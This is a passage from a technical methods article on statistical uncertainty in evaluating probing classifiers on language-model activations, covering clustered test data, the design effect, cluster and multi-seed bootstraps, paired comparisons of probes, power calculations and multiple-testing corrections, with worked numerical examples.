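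For a system that passes the probe's uncertain cases to a language model, the team combined the two kinds of error bar by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. They approximated the system's error as (1 − f) × probe error + f × language model error, where f is the share of cases passed on, about 8%. The probe accounts for almost all of the combined error bar's width. The approximation treats the cases passed on as typical, although the system selects them because they are difficult.

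The type of probe can affect results even when no one searches over seeds. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) scored seven sentence-embedding methods on nine English probing tasks, using four types of classifier and six training-set sizes from 2,000 to 100,000, with 10,000 test examples throughout. For each classifier, they correlated the seven methods' scores at one training size with their scores at another. The average correlation was about 0.6 for naive Bayes and above 0.8 for the other three. The lowest correlation between two sizes ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the classifier.

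With 10,000 test examples, sampling noise in each score is small, so most of this disagreement comes from the training-set size. Two researchers who each used a different size could have ranked the sentence vectors differently, and running five seeds at either size would not have revealed this. Trying several classifiers and sizes and reporting only the best test score also biases the result upward, just as choosing the best layer does.

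## Grouped test examples and several seeds in one interval

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a score would vary if someone repeated the study, so the bootstrap should resample whatever would be new in the repeat. If a repeat would use new sentences, the bootstrap should resample sentences, even when the probe labels every token. If a repeat would also start from a newly trained base model, the bootstrap should resample base models too.

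Resampling test examples one at a time is correct only if they were sampled independently, which is often not the case in probing datasets. A part-of-speech probe's 1,000 test tokens may come from only 40 sentences, and an unusual sentence can cause errors on many of its tokens. Datasets for truth probes often fill one template, such as "The city of ___ is in ___", with hundreds of names, so a probe that handles the wording badly fails on all of them. If a dataset has ten questions about a person the base model has learned little about, the probe's ten results will tend to be alike.

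Statisticians call a group of related test examples a cluster. Reblitz-Richardson's moral sentence pairs are clusters of two, so a test set of 40 pairs has 80 sentences but only 40 independent units.

Clusters in the population don't by themselves make ordinary intervals unreliable. Anglin simulated 2,000 people who each wrote 60 texts and drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole pool. The ordinary intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, although some texts had the same author. The problem arises when a researcher picks a few people, templates or entities and then takes many examples from each, as in most probing datasets.

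The right unit to resample therefore depends on the claim. If the claim is only that a probe works on statements from the paper's ten templates, a repeat of the experiment would use the same ten, so the templates add no uncertainty. If the claim is about factual statements in general, a repeat would use new templates, so the bootstrap has to resample templates.

### Groups split between training and test

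Clusters can also bias the score itself. For example, in the AI Alignment Forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) trained probes on the language model LLaMA-2-13B using about 1,500 statements about the locations of cities and about 1,500 negations of them. As a control, Marks trained the same probes on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, and some of them scored below 50% on a two-way choice.

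A probe that learns nothing should score about 50%, so a commenter asked how a score could be lower. The explanation in the discussion was the random 80/20 split. Suppose the dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false, and eight of them land in the training set. If the two test statements are both true, the training set has three true and five false ones. A probe that has learned only to recognise India will then label both test statements false and get both wrong. If both test statements are false, it will label them true and again get both wrong. If there is one of each, the training set is tied and the probe gets one right on average.

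The two test statements have the same label 44% of the time, so this probe's expected accuracy is 0.56 × 0.5, or 28%. The effect is probably smaller for real probes, which mix many weak cues. The activations had 5,120 dimensions and the training set had only about 2,400 statements, so a linear probe could easily have memorised which names went with which label.

A statement and its negation also have opposite labels, so if the split separates them, a probe that memorises one will be wrong about the other. The extreme case is leave-one-out cross-validation on a balanced dataset, where removing one example leaves its class in the minority. A probe that always predicts the majority class of its training set then gets every example wrong.

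One commenter suggested drawing both the training and the test set with replacement from the full dataset. That removes the negative correlation but allows the same statement to appear in both sets. Marks instead reran the probes on 10,000 inputs built from generated text, to check that scores far below 50% do not arise with more data. The rerun changed both the task and the dataset size, so it does not isolate the cause. However, the arithmetic above shows that the split alone can produce such scores.

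The better remedy is a group-wise split, which puts every statement about India, and every negation of one, on the same side of the train-test split. The probe then cannot learn anything about India that affects its test score. The *GroupKFold* class in the Python library scikit-learn makes such splits.

Random splits can also push scores up, because a probe can memorise groups whose members share a label. In *RAPTOR*, the probe's lead over a more complex method nearly disappeared once the researchers kept all statements about a subject in the same split. Behbahani, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) found a more direct leak in *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection*. They had pasted cut-out hands into their training images, and two of the cutouts came from test photographs. They discarded the experiment and reran it with cutouts from the training set.

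Whether to split by group depends on how someone will use the probe. Anglin advises splitting by person if a classifier will be used on people who are not in the data. If the available texts are the whole population of interest, the classifier can legitimately use the habits of particular people, and a random split is fine. Most claims about what a layer encodes need a group split, because they are meant to hold for entities outside the dataset.

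### The design effect

Splitting the data by group removes the bias, but an interval that treats the test examples as independent will still be too narrow. The design effect measures how much too narrow it is.

Suppose each cluster has m test examples. Each example scores 1 or 0 with variance σ², and two examples from the same cluster have correlation ρ, called the intra-class correlation. The variance of a cluster's total score is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ² each:

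mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × (1 + ρ(m − 1)).

With independent examples it would be mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect,

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

The effective sample size is the number of test examples divided by the design effect, and it estimates how many independent examples would give the same precision. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

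The table applies this to the running example with ρ = 0.1. The intervals are Wilson intervals with the effective sample size in place of 1,000. The effective sample size is first multiplied by (1.96/t)², as Anglin recommends, where t comes from Student's distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus one. This correction is needed because a few clusters give a poor estimate of how much clusters differ.

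| Test set of 1,000 | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval for 0.903 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unrelated examples | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.883–0.920 |
| 100 templates, 10 statements each | 1.9 | 526 | 0.874–0.926 |
| 20 templates, 50 statements each | 5.9 | 169 | 0.845–0.941 |
| 10 templates, 100 statements each | 10.9 | 92 | 0.810–0.953 |

Filling the same templates with more names soon stops helping. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clusters divided by ρ, so ten templates with ρ = 0.1 are worth at most 100 independent examples. In Anglin's example, with 400 labelled texts in total, a score of 0.90 and ρ = 0.1, the interval extends 0.043 on each side if each person contributes 10 texts and 0.093 if each contributes 50.

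The correlation ρ describes the probe's errors, not the texts, so it can differ between layers and between probes on the same test set. A researcher therefore has to estimate it from each probe's stored results. Anglin does this with an analysis of variance, which compares variation between clusters with variation within them.

For recall, m is the number of class members in each group. If the 30 members of class C come from six templates, five from each, a within-template correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.4 and an effective sample size of about 21.

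The average cluster size is a common approximation for m, but it can be far too small when clusters are very unequal. The same derivation gives the exact m, which is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of examples. Suppose one template supplies 500 of the 1,000 statements and the other 500 are unrelated. The average cluster size is about 2, which gives a design effect of 1.1, but the exact design effect is 26.

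The correlation can also be negative. If a probe ignores the difference between the two sentences in each moral/immoral pair, it gives both the same label and gets exactly one right. Then ρ is −1, and the design effect is zero because the probe scores exactly 50% on every test set of such pairs.

At the other extreme, ρ = 1 means that the examples in a cluster are all right or all wrong together, so the effective sample size is the number of clusters. Bin Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, made this cautious assumption in a study of heat maps, which show how much each pixel contributed to a network's prediction. In one test they deleted up to 100 high-scoring pixels per image, one at a time, and counted how often the prediction moved in the direction the heat map implied. One method was right 53.4% of the time on 743 images. Treating the roughly 74,000 deletions as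 independent would give an interval of 0.530 to 0.538, clearly above chance. Using the number of images as the sample size gives 0.498 to 0.570, which includes 0.5. Bin Zaqy and Bent therefore do not claim that the method beat chance, and they describe their intervals as approximate.

### Cluster bootstrap and hierarchical bootstrap

Macro-F1 has no ready-made interval formula for clustered data, but the bootstrap needs only one change, which is to resample clusters instead of individual examples. This requires storing each example's cluster along with its true label and prediction.

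- The cluster bootstrap draws clusters with replacement and keeps every example of each cluster drawn.
- The hierarchical bootstrap draws clusters with replacement, then draws examples with replacement within each of them.

*PRISM* used the cluster approach, resampling families of test scenarios. Rare classes cause more trouble in a cluster bootstrap than in an ordinary one. If the 30 members of class C all come from three of 100 templates, about 5% of cluster resamples contain no C, even though the class looks large enough.

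Anglin compared the two bootstraps by simulation. Each simulated person had their own probability of a correct classification, drawn from a distribution with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1, which makes ρ about 0.11. She sampled 5 to 50 people, with about 3 texts each in one condition and about 30 in the other, and repeated this 1,000 times for each number of people.

Ignoring the clusters reduced coverage moderately with 3 texts per person and severely with 30. With 3 texts, ordinary bootstrap intervals averaged about 92% coverage, even with pseudo-counts. With 30, the unadjusted Agresti–Coull interval covered the true value only about 65% of the time. Both figures are close to the coverage implied by the design effect, which is 1.22 with 3 texts per person (92% coverage) and 4.2 with 30 (66%).

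The adjusted Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals had about the right coverage in both conditions. The correction for the number of clusters mattered more with 30 texts. With 20 people, Agresti–Coull coverage was 93.0% without the correction and 94.7% with it.

For the bootstraps, Anglin extended her pseudo-counts to clustered data by adding one invented person with one correct and one incorrect text. For F1, the invented person has one text in each cell of the two-class confusion matrix. With 3 texts per person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage then stayed close to 95%, while the hierarchical bootstrap's was always above 95%, so its intervals were wider than necessary. With 30 texts per person, the hierarchical bootstrap was closer to 95%. For 20 people, its coverage was 94.7%, compared with 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap.

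This reversal may come from two errors that partly cancel. Each cluster's observed accuracy already contains noise from its limited number of examples. Drawing whole clusters reproduces that noise once, and drawing again within clusters adds it a second time. In Anglin's conditions, this duplication makes the standard error about 22% too large with 3 texts per person and about 10% too large with 30. But percentile intervals are too narrow when there are few units to resample, by about 9% with 20 clusters. With 20 people and 30 texts each, the two errors nearly cancel.

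If so, the hierarchical bootstrap's good result depends on having few clusters. With several hundred clusters, nothing would offset the duplicated noise, and the cluster bootstrap would be the better choice. Anglin recommends the cluster bootstrap with pseudo-counts when each person has about 3 texts. With more texts she recommends the adjusted formulas, or the hierarchical bootstrap with pseudo-counts for measures such as F1. Her simulations cover one value of ρ, one true score and at most 50 people.

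### Resampling seeds and test items together

Seeds form another level of grouping, because all predictions from one training run share the effects of its seed. Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap for this situation, to go with their 25 training runs of BERT. It starts from a table of stored predictions with one row for each test item and one column for each seed.

1. Draw as many rows as the table has, with replacement.
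2. Draw as many columns as the table has, with replacement.
3. For each column drawn, compute the score on the rows drawn.
4. Average these scores over the columns.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 many times and take percentiles of the averages, or count how many fall below a threshold.

The goal is to estimate the average score over all seeds and all test items of the same kind. The error has two main parts, one that shrinks with more seeds and one that shrinks with more test items, so a precise estimate needs enough of both. Sellam and colleagues proved that the method gives the right distribution for scores that average over examples, such as accuracy, when the numbers of seeds and test items are both large. They expect it to work for measures such as AUC as well.

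The procedure assumes a crossed design, in which the probes from every seed are evaluated on the same test items. A hard test set then lowers the scores in every column, so step 1 has to use the same rows for all columns. If the code drew new rows for each column, the item noise would average out over seeds and the interval would be too narrow.

Other sources of variation are nested. If a researcher trains five probes on each of 25 base models, probe 3 on one base model does not correspond to probe 3 on another. Sellam and colleagues resample only the base models and average over the five probes for each one. This is a cluster bootstrap, with the base model as the cluster.

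Some test sets are also crossed. If a researcher fills each of ten templates with the same 100 cities, each example belongs to both a template and a city. Resampling only the templates misses the variation from cities that are hard in every template. The same two-way draw works here, with templates as columns and cities as rows.

Sellam and colleagues tried the method on gender bias in coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a pronoun refers to. They trained a small two-layer network on the activations of a frozen BERT, so their classifier was a probe, though they didn't call it one. The test had 720 sentences built from templates covering 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation, across occupations, between the classifier's gender preference and official US employment statistics.

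They compared two ways of reducing the bias with sentences whose pronouns were swapped, which were to continue training the 25 existing models on them or to train 25 new models from scratch. The average correlation was 0.256 for continued training and 0.192 for training from scratch. The table shows how the evidence for this difference depends on what the bootstrap resamples. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the difference was reversed.

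| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Base models only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Base models and occupations | 0.132 |

A researcher who resampled only the models would have reported a clear improvement, but the evidence is weak when both sources of variation are included. Each row uses the same data, so the difference comes entirely from what the analysis holds fixed.

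For the bias measure, Sellam and colleagues resampled the 60 occupations, which are the natural clusters. For accuracy, they resampled all 720 sentences as if they were independent, although each occupation supplies 12 on average. They found no significant change in accuracy, and accounting for the clusters would probably have weakened the evidence for a change further.

### Claims that need several base models

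A claim about one released model, such as "layer 14 of this model separates true from false statements about cities", needs an interval over statements or entities, and perhaps over probe seeds.

Claims about a training procedure, including its architecture and data, need evidence from several base models. Such claims include that one architecture encodes syntax better than another, that a change to the training data removes a feature, or that models learn one property before another. Reblitz-Richardson's order of onset times is a claim of the last kind if readers apply it beyond OLMo-2 1B, but all the probes in that study, whatever their seeds, came from checkpoints of one training run.

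The effect of the base model's seed depends on the measure. In the coreference study, accuracy barely changed between the 25 original models (62.6%, plus or minus 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. To check whether the classifiers caused this range, Sellam and colleagues averaged the correlations of five classifiers for each model. These averages had a spread of 0.11, compared with 0.05 for averages of five classifiers drawn at random regardless of model, so most of the variation came from the models.

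They also trained 25 more classifiers on each of several models. The average correlation was 0.368 for one model and 0.571 for another (p = 0.009). Running many classifier seeds on only one of these models would have given a precise estimate that did not hold for the other.

Differences between seeds seem to show up more when the test data differs from the training data. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned BERT models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test data, models from different pretraining seeds agreed on 90.1% of examples, and models that shared a pretraining seed agreed on 93.6%. On examples designed to defeat a common shortcut, these figures fell to 81.9% and 88.3%, and accuracy varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. Fine-tuning updated all the models' weights, so the figures may not carry over to probes, but a probe tested on new templates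 or a new domain also faces data that differs from its training data.

Anyone can probe the 25 released BERT models without having to train them. Sellam and colleagues also mention Mistral, a parallel project that released ten GPT-2 models. Such suites can show how much a type of probing result varies between training runs, but their models are small by current standards, so the findings are only suggestive for a much larger model that was trained only once.

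### When the two sources disagree

Bin Zaqy and Bent report both kinds of uncertainty side by side, showing how much they can differ. They trained the same image network from five seeds to predict where a person is looking. They then deleted the pixels that each of two heat-map methods ranked highest and measured how far the predicted direction moved. A larger movement means the method found pixels the network depended on.

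They analysed the difference between the methods in two ways. In the first, they averaged the difference over the five networks for each of 2,996 images and bootstrapped the images. In the second, they computed one difference per network and ran a t-test on the five values. The table gives five of the nine deletion levels, in degrees. The seed-level intervals are calculated from the means and standard deviations they report.

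| Pixels deleted | Mean difference | Interval over images | Interval over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1.97 | 1.88 to 2.07 | 1.39 to 2.55 |
| 60% | +0.87 | 0.77 to 0.98 | −0.17 to 1.91 |
| 70% | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.14 | −0.97 to 1.09 |
| 80% | −0.48 | −0.53 to −0.42 | −1.65 to 0.69 |
| 90% | −0.35 | −0.39 to −0.32 | −1.44 to 0.74 |

At 10%, the conclusion is the same either way, but the interval over seeds is about six times as wide. Bin Zaqy and Bent base their conclusion on the seed-level figure.

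Their 70% result changed as they added seeds. With three seeds, the difference was about 0.09 degrees and the image bootstrap interval excluded zero, but the seed-level test was far from significant. With five seeds, the difference shrank, only two of the five networks favoured the new method, and neither analysis found a significant difference. They point out that more training runs resolved the disagreement between the analyses, and that more images would not have.

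The two intervals still disagree at 60%, 80% and 90%, where the image-bootstrap interval excludes zero and the seed-level interval contains it. At 80% and 90% the image bootstrap favours the older method, so a paper with only that analysis would have confidently reported that the ranking of the methods had reversed.

Both intervals are valid, but they answer different questions. The interval over images applies to these five networks, whose average difference at 80% is probably negative. The interval over seeds applies to networks trained in this way, and for them the sign is unknown. Neither interval includes variation between people, because all 2,996 images show one person, so we can't tell from these data how much the result would change with someone else's face.

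Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found similar instability when comparing two methods for compressing a language model's weights to four bits each. Both methods are tuned on a small sample of text. Singh drew that sample with five different seeds and scored the compressed models on the same test items. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing the sample reversed which method scored higher. The gaps were small enough that papers would ordinarily call them ties.

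### Why a few seeds are too few to resample

The Multi-Bootstrap works well with 25 base models, but most probing papers use only three to five seeds, which is too few for resampling with replacement to estimate seed variance reliably.

A bootstrap over three seeds has 27 equally likely ordered draws, and one of them repeats the lowest score three times. The probability of that draw is 3.7%, more than the 2.5% that a 95% percentile interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. If the scores vary independently, all three fall on the same side of their distribution's median with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. An interval that a paper labels as 95% therefore contains the median about 75% of the time.

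Behbahani and colleagues trained each of seven image detectors with four seeds and listed all 4⁴ = 256 possible bootstrap draws instead of simulating them. This removes the simulation noise but adds no information. For four roughly normal scores, a percentile interval is about half as wide as the t-interval, and for five it is about 63% as wide. Behbahani and colleagues state that an interval excluding zero shows agreement among these runs, not statistical significance, and that the intervals leave out the uncertainty from a test set of 31 photographs, only two of which show glass.

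In a sign test, four seeds cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, even if the same probe does better on all of them. If each seed were equally likely to favour either probe, all four would favour the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. The probability is 0.0625 for five seeds and 0.031 for six. A t-test can give smaller p-values with the same seeds, but only by assuming that the differences between the probes are roughly normal, which a handful of values cannot confirm.

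The Multi-Bootstrap can give a small p-value despite this limit. Sellam and colleagues used it on five seeds to test whether doubling BERT's training improved performance on a language task, and obtained p < 0.001 for a gain of 0.7 points. A one-sided sign test on five seeds cannot give a p-value below 0.031. If all five seeds favour longer training, every resample of those seeds will too, so the small p-value depends heavily on the assumption that the five seeds represent other seeds.

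With few seeds it is safer to estimate the two parts separately and add their variances:

standard error = √( SE² over test clusters + s²/k ),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores over k seeds that share one test set. Student's t distribution then supplies the multiplier. The Welch–Satterthwaite formula, standard in statistics packages, gives its degrees of freedom, and the result is small when the seeds supply most of the variance.

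Suppose the invented probe's 1,000 test examples come from 100 templates with ρ = 0.1, which gives a standard error of 0.0129. Five probe seeds average 0.903 with a standard deviation of 0.010. The combined standard error is 0.0137, which gives an interval of 0.876 to 0.930. The templates account for most of the width, so training more probes would hardly narrow it.

Suppose the five runs are five separately trained base models, with a standard deviation of 0.030. The combined standard error is 0.0186 and the t multiplier rises to 2.14. The interval becomes 0.863 to 0.943, more than twice as wide as the Wilson interval of 0.883 to 0.920 for a fixed probe and independent examples.

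Adding the variances slightly overestimates the uncertainty, because some of the spread between seeds comes from how particular probes perform on particular test items, and the standard error over clusters already includes part of that. The formula does not work if each seed also draws its own test set, as in *RAPTOR*, because it would count test-sampling noise twice.

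## Comparing two probes, two layers, or a probe with a control

Researchers mostly use probing tables to claim that one layer encodes a property better than another, that a new type of probe beats an old one, or that a trained network scores higher than an untrained one. Each claim is about a difference between two scores, so it needs an interval for the difference.

Suppose the original probe scores 0.903 on 1,000 test examples and a new probe scores 0.915 on the same examples. The Wilson intervals are 0.883 to 0.920 for the original and 0.896 to 0.931 for the new probe. These intervals overlap, but overlap is a poor guide to whether the probes are equally good, for two reasons.

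### Why overlapping intervals do not settle it

The first problem is that two 95% intervals can overlap when the difference between the scores is statistically significant, even if the scores are independent. If both scores have the same standard error, their intervals separate only when the scores are at least 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is only √2 times as large as that of one score, so the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the scores are 1.96 × √2 = 2.77 standard errors apart. Greenland and colleagues give the example of the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although the test for a difference gives p = 0.03.

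The other problem is that the two scores are not independent, because both probes labelled the same examples and most of the hard ones are hard for both. The table counts the examples that both probes labelled correctly.

| | New probe right | New probe wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe right | 885 | 18 | 903 |
| Original probe wrong | 30 | 67 | 97 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

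The 952 examples on which both probes were right or both were wrong add nothing to the difference. A paired comparison gives each example +1 if only the new probe got it right, −1 if only the original did, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is (30 − 18)/1,000 = 0.012, and its standard error is

√( ( (30 + 18)/1,000 − 0.012² ) / 1,000 ) = 0.0069.

The 95% interval for the difference is therefore −0.002 to 0.026. An unpaired analysis of the same data takes the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is 0.0129, and gives an interval of −0.013 to 0.037, almost twice as wide.

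Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the connection between the two analyses as

paired SE = √( SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation ),

where the correlation is between the two sets of per-example scores. For the two probes it is 0.71. Miller recommends the paired version whenever two models answer the same questions, because scores tend to be positively correlated even across unrelated models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes the same recommendation on the ground that the extra precision costs nothing.

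The paired interval depends on how often the two probes disagree as well as on their accuracies. In the next table, the accuracies stay at 0.903 and 0.915 and only the disagreement rate changes.

| Only the new probe right | Only the original right | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.005 to 0.019 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.002 to 0.022 |
| 30 | 18 | −0.002 to 0.026 |
| 97 | 85 | −0.014 to 0.038 |

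In the first two rows, the new probe is better by the usual standard, yet its score of 0.915 lies inside the original probe's interval. Greenland and colleagues note that when one interval contains the other estimate, the difference is not significant at 0.05, but this holds only for independent estimates. A reader with a published table has only the accuracies and cannot tell which row applies, but adding the two disagreement counts to the table would fix this.

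McNemar's test uses the same two counts. Its statistic is (30 − 18)²/(30 + 18) = 3.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance at 0.05 (p = 0.083). An exact binomial test is better when there are few disagreements. It gives p = 0.11, the probability that 48 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 18. The data lean towards the new probe but don't rule out a tie.

Probes at two layers of one base model are paired in the same way if they share test examples. The calculation is not valid when someone picks the best layer by its test score and then compares it with the runner-up, because that choice biases the difference upward.

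### The paired bootstrap for macro-F1

Macro-F1 has no per-example score to subtract, so the pairing has to happen during bootstrap resampling. *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (2022) describes a procedure that works for any measure. It resamples examples as the ordinary bootstrap does, but each draw keeps an example's true label together with both probes' predictions, and each resample yields the difference between the two probes' scores instead of a single score. Drawing separate examples for each probe would give an unpaired interval.

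For the running example, suppose the new probe's 30 gains are 18 As, 11 Bs and one C, and its 18 losses are 10 As, 5 Bs and 3 Cs. Suppose also that the changed predictions for As and Bs move between A and B, and those for Cs move between C and A. The new probe then has the following confusion matrix.

| | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True A | 768 | 27 | 5 | 800 |
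| True B | 34 | 131 | 5 | 170 |
| True C | 10 | 4 | 16 | 30 |

From the first probe to the second, F1 rises from 0.945 to 0.953 on A and from 0.749 to 0.789 on B, but falls from 0.621 to 0.571 on C. Macro-F1 is 0.771 for both. Applying the influence method to the difference gives a paired interval of about ±0.036, compared with ±0.08 for the unpaired interval. The four Cs on which the probes disagree account for 80% of the variance. Collecting more Cs would therefore do far more than collecting more As to show which probe has the better macro-F1.

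A class that is missing from a resample distorts a difference between two probes more than it distorts a single score. Suppose a resample contains no true C, the original probe still labels one example C, and the new probe labels none. If the scoring code averages over whatever classes it finds, it averages three F1 scores for the original probe, including a zero for C, but only two for the new one. If both probes have F1 scores of 0.945 on A and 0.749 on B, that alone creates a gap of 0.28. *When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of forecasting clinical assessments, avoids this by fixing the set of classes from the training data and scoring an absent class as zero in every resample. The researchers also resampled the 539 test patients instead of individual records, and used the same resamples for every predictor, so their differences are both paired and clustered.

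A paired bootstrap over test examples still holds the stored predictions fixed, so its interval leaves out variation between runs. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2026) used a language model to sort texts into categories. On a set of legal provisions, the new method beat the runner-up by 1.2 points of macro-F1, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.2. The researchers computed the intervals from a separate run of the classifier. Because the classifier is not deterministic, the scores from that run differed from those in the main table by up to 1.8 points. Rerunning the classifier could therefore move a score by more than the gain.

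### Small gains and few seeds

When the claim is about a training recipe, the comparison should also cover seeds. Du (2025), in *When +1% Is Not Enough*, proposes a protocol for researchers who can afford only a few runs:

1. For each seed, train the baseline and the variant with the same seed and data split, and record the difference in test accuracy.
2. Compute a BCa bootstrap interval for the average difference by resampling the per-seed differences.
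3. Run a sign-flip test. If the variant makes no difference, each per-seed difference is as likely to be negative as positive, so flip the signs at random many times and count how often the average lands at least as far from zero as the observed one.
4. Claim an improvement only if the whole interval is above zero and the p-value is below 0.05.

Du tested this protocol with three seeds on two image-classification datasets and one news-headline dataset, using modest changes such as label smoothing, which softens the training labels. The average gains in six comparisons ranged from 0.64 to 1.82 points. The BCa interval excluded zero in five of the six, but the sign-flip p-values were all between 0.24 and 0.50, so none counted as an improvement under the protocol. An unpaired t-test gave p = 0.03 and p = 0.003 for the two comparisons on news headlines.

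The protocol could not have declared a gain significant with three seeds. The smallest exact p-value of the sign-flip test is then 0.25, the same as for the sign test, so even a gain of 30 points would have failed. Du acknowledges that the small number of differences causes this and defends it as a guardrail against overclaiming. But a test that cannot reach significance provides no evidence about whether these gains were real. Du also expects the protocol to detect moderate effects with five or more seeds, although it needs at least six.

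Du included two comparisons with no change, as a check on false positives. The two models in each had identical settings and seeds, so every difference was exactly zero, and the check could not show how often the protocol would count noise as a gain.

Pairing runs by seed is worth adopting for probes. It helps most when the seed sets the data split, because a hard split lowers both scores. Giving a linear probe and a multilayer perceptron the same seed for their initial weights would help little. Most probes train quickly, so a probing study rarely has a reason to stop at three seeds. If a method includes a search over seeds, the comparison has to include that search, as in the best-of-100 comparisons in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

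### Power, and how large a probing dataset should be

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size. If the new probe were truly 1.2 points better and the two probes disagreed on 4.8% of inputs, an interval computed from 1,000 test inputs would exclude zero only about 41% of the time.

Miller gives the sample size needed for a chosen power. For two fixed probes scored right or wrong it reduces to

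n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (disagreement rate − δ²) / δ²,

where δ is the difference to detect, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-positive rate and 0.84 to 80% power. The table uses the running example's disagreement rate of 4.8%. The last column gives the requirement if the researcher ignores the pairing.

| True difference | Test examples, paired | Test examples, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 15,100 | 51,900 |
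| 1 point | 3,760 | 13,000 |
| 2 points | 930 | 3,200 |
| 3 points | 410 | 1,400 |

The formula should use the smallest difference that would matter. A difference observed in a small pilot is a poor substitute because it is too uncertain. The paired interval above, for example, includes both a true difference of 2.6 points, which would take about 550 examples to detect, and zero, which cannot be detected with any number of examples. Computing power from the observed difference after the study also adds nothing because, as Greenland and colleagues point out, it only restates the p-value.

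Low power also distorts the differences that do reach significance. With 1,000 examples and 4.8% disagreement, the observed gap has to be about 1.4 points before the interval excludes zero. If the true gap is half a point, every significant result will overstate it at least nearly threefold. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) found that underpowered experiments are widespread in language-processing research and warned that their significant results will exaggerate the true effect or even reverse it. Even with 80% power each, two independent studies will disagree about significance 32% of the time (Greenland et al.).

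Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, made an early attempt to choose the size of a probing dataset in advance. The researcher runs both probes on a small pilot dataset and measures the gap between their accuracies. A bound from learning theory then gives the number of training examples at which each probe's accuracy should be within half that gap of the best it could reach. The validation and test sets are each a quarter the size of the training set. If the pilot gap is only around half a percentage point, they suggest that the comparison has probably "collapsed", meaning that the two set-ups are equivalent and more data will not separate them.

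For a linear probe on activations with 768 dimensions, their formula simplifies to about 384 divided by the squared gap. A gap of 0.1313 requires 22,263 training examples, and the running example's gap of 0.012 would require 2.7 million.

Zhu and colleagues checked the recommendations by simulation. They repeatedly drew a subset of the test data, ran McNemar's test on each draw, and took the share of significant results as the power. On a verb-tense task, 1,024 test examples were too few to distinguish probes on BERT from probes on GloVe (an older set of fixed word vectors) with 80% power, but 4,096 were enough. That corresponds to 16,384 training examples, whereas the formula had recommended between 158,315 and 4.6 million, depending on which pilot supplied the gap. On a task about swapped words, even 16,384 test examples did not separate a linear probe from a small multilayer perceptron,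 and they treat that comparison as collapsed.

The recommended sample sizes were therefore sufficient but far larger than necessary, and they varied 29-fold between pilots because the formula divides by the square of a noisy gap. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because Zhu and colleagues miscount the possible probes. They multiply 2³² by 769, for 769 weights of 32 bits each, but the number of combinations is 2³² raised to the power 769. With that count, the formula would require about 350 times as much data. The paper's simulated power curves are more useful, and a researcher with a pilot dataset can produce them from two columns of stored predictions.

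### Many layers and many models

If a study tests 12 layers at the 0.05 level, the tests are independent, and no layer has a real effect, the probability of at least one "significant" layer is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Layers of one model are correlated, which lowers this probability, but it stays above 5%.

The Bonferroni correction compares each p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, however the tests are correlated. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The example below applies Holm's method to an invented comparison of two probes at six layers.

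| Layer | p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.001 | 0.05/6 = 0.0083 | significant |
| 7 | 0.006 | 0.05/5 = 0.0100 | significant |
| 9 | 0.011 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | significant |
| 6 | 0.020 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | stop |
| 10 | 0.040 | not tested | not significant |
| 5 | 0.300 | not tested | not significant |

Without a correction, five layers would pass. Bonferroni would keep two, since it holds every p-value to 0.0083.

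The number of tests to correct for depends on the claim. If researchers choose one layer on validation data and test only that layer, they need no correction. If they report whichever layers reached significance, every layer tested counts, which makes 72 tests for six base models of 12 layers each. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, reanalysed a public leaderboard this way and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant after correction.

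### Comparing a probe with a control

A probe can also be compared with a control. The running example's accuracy of 0.903 is 10.3 points above the 0.800 from always answering A. That margin shows that the activations carry some information about the labels, but an untrained network's activations would too, because random layers still pass on a scrambled version of the input words.

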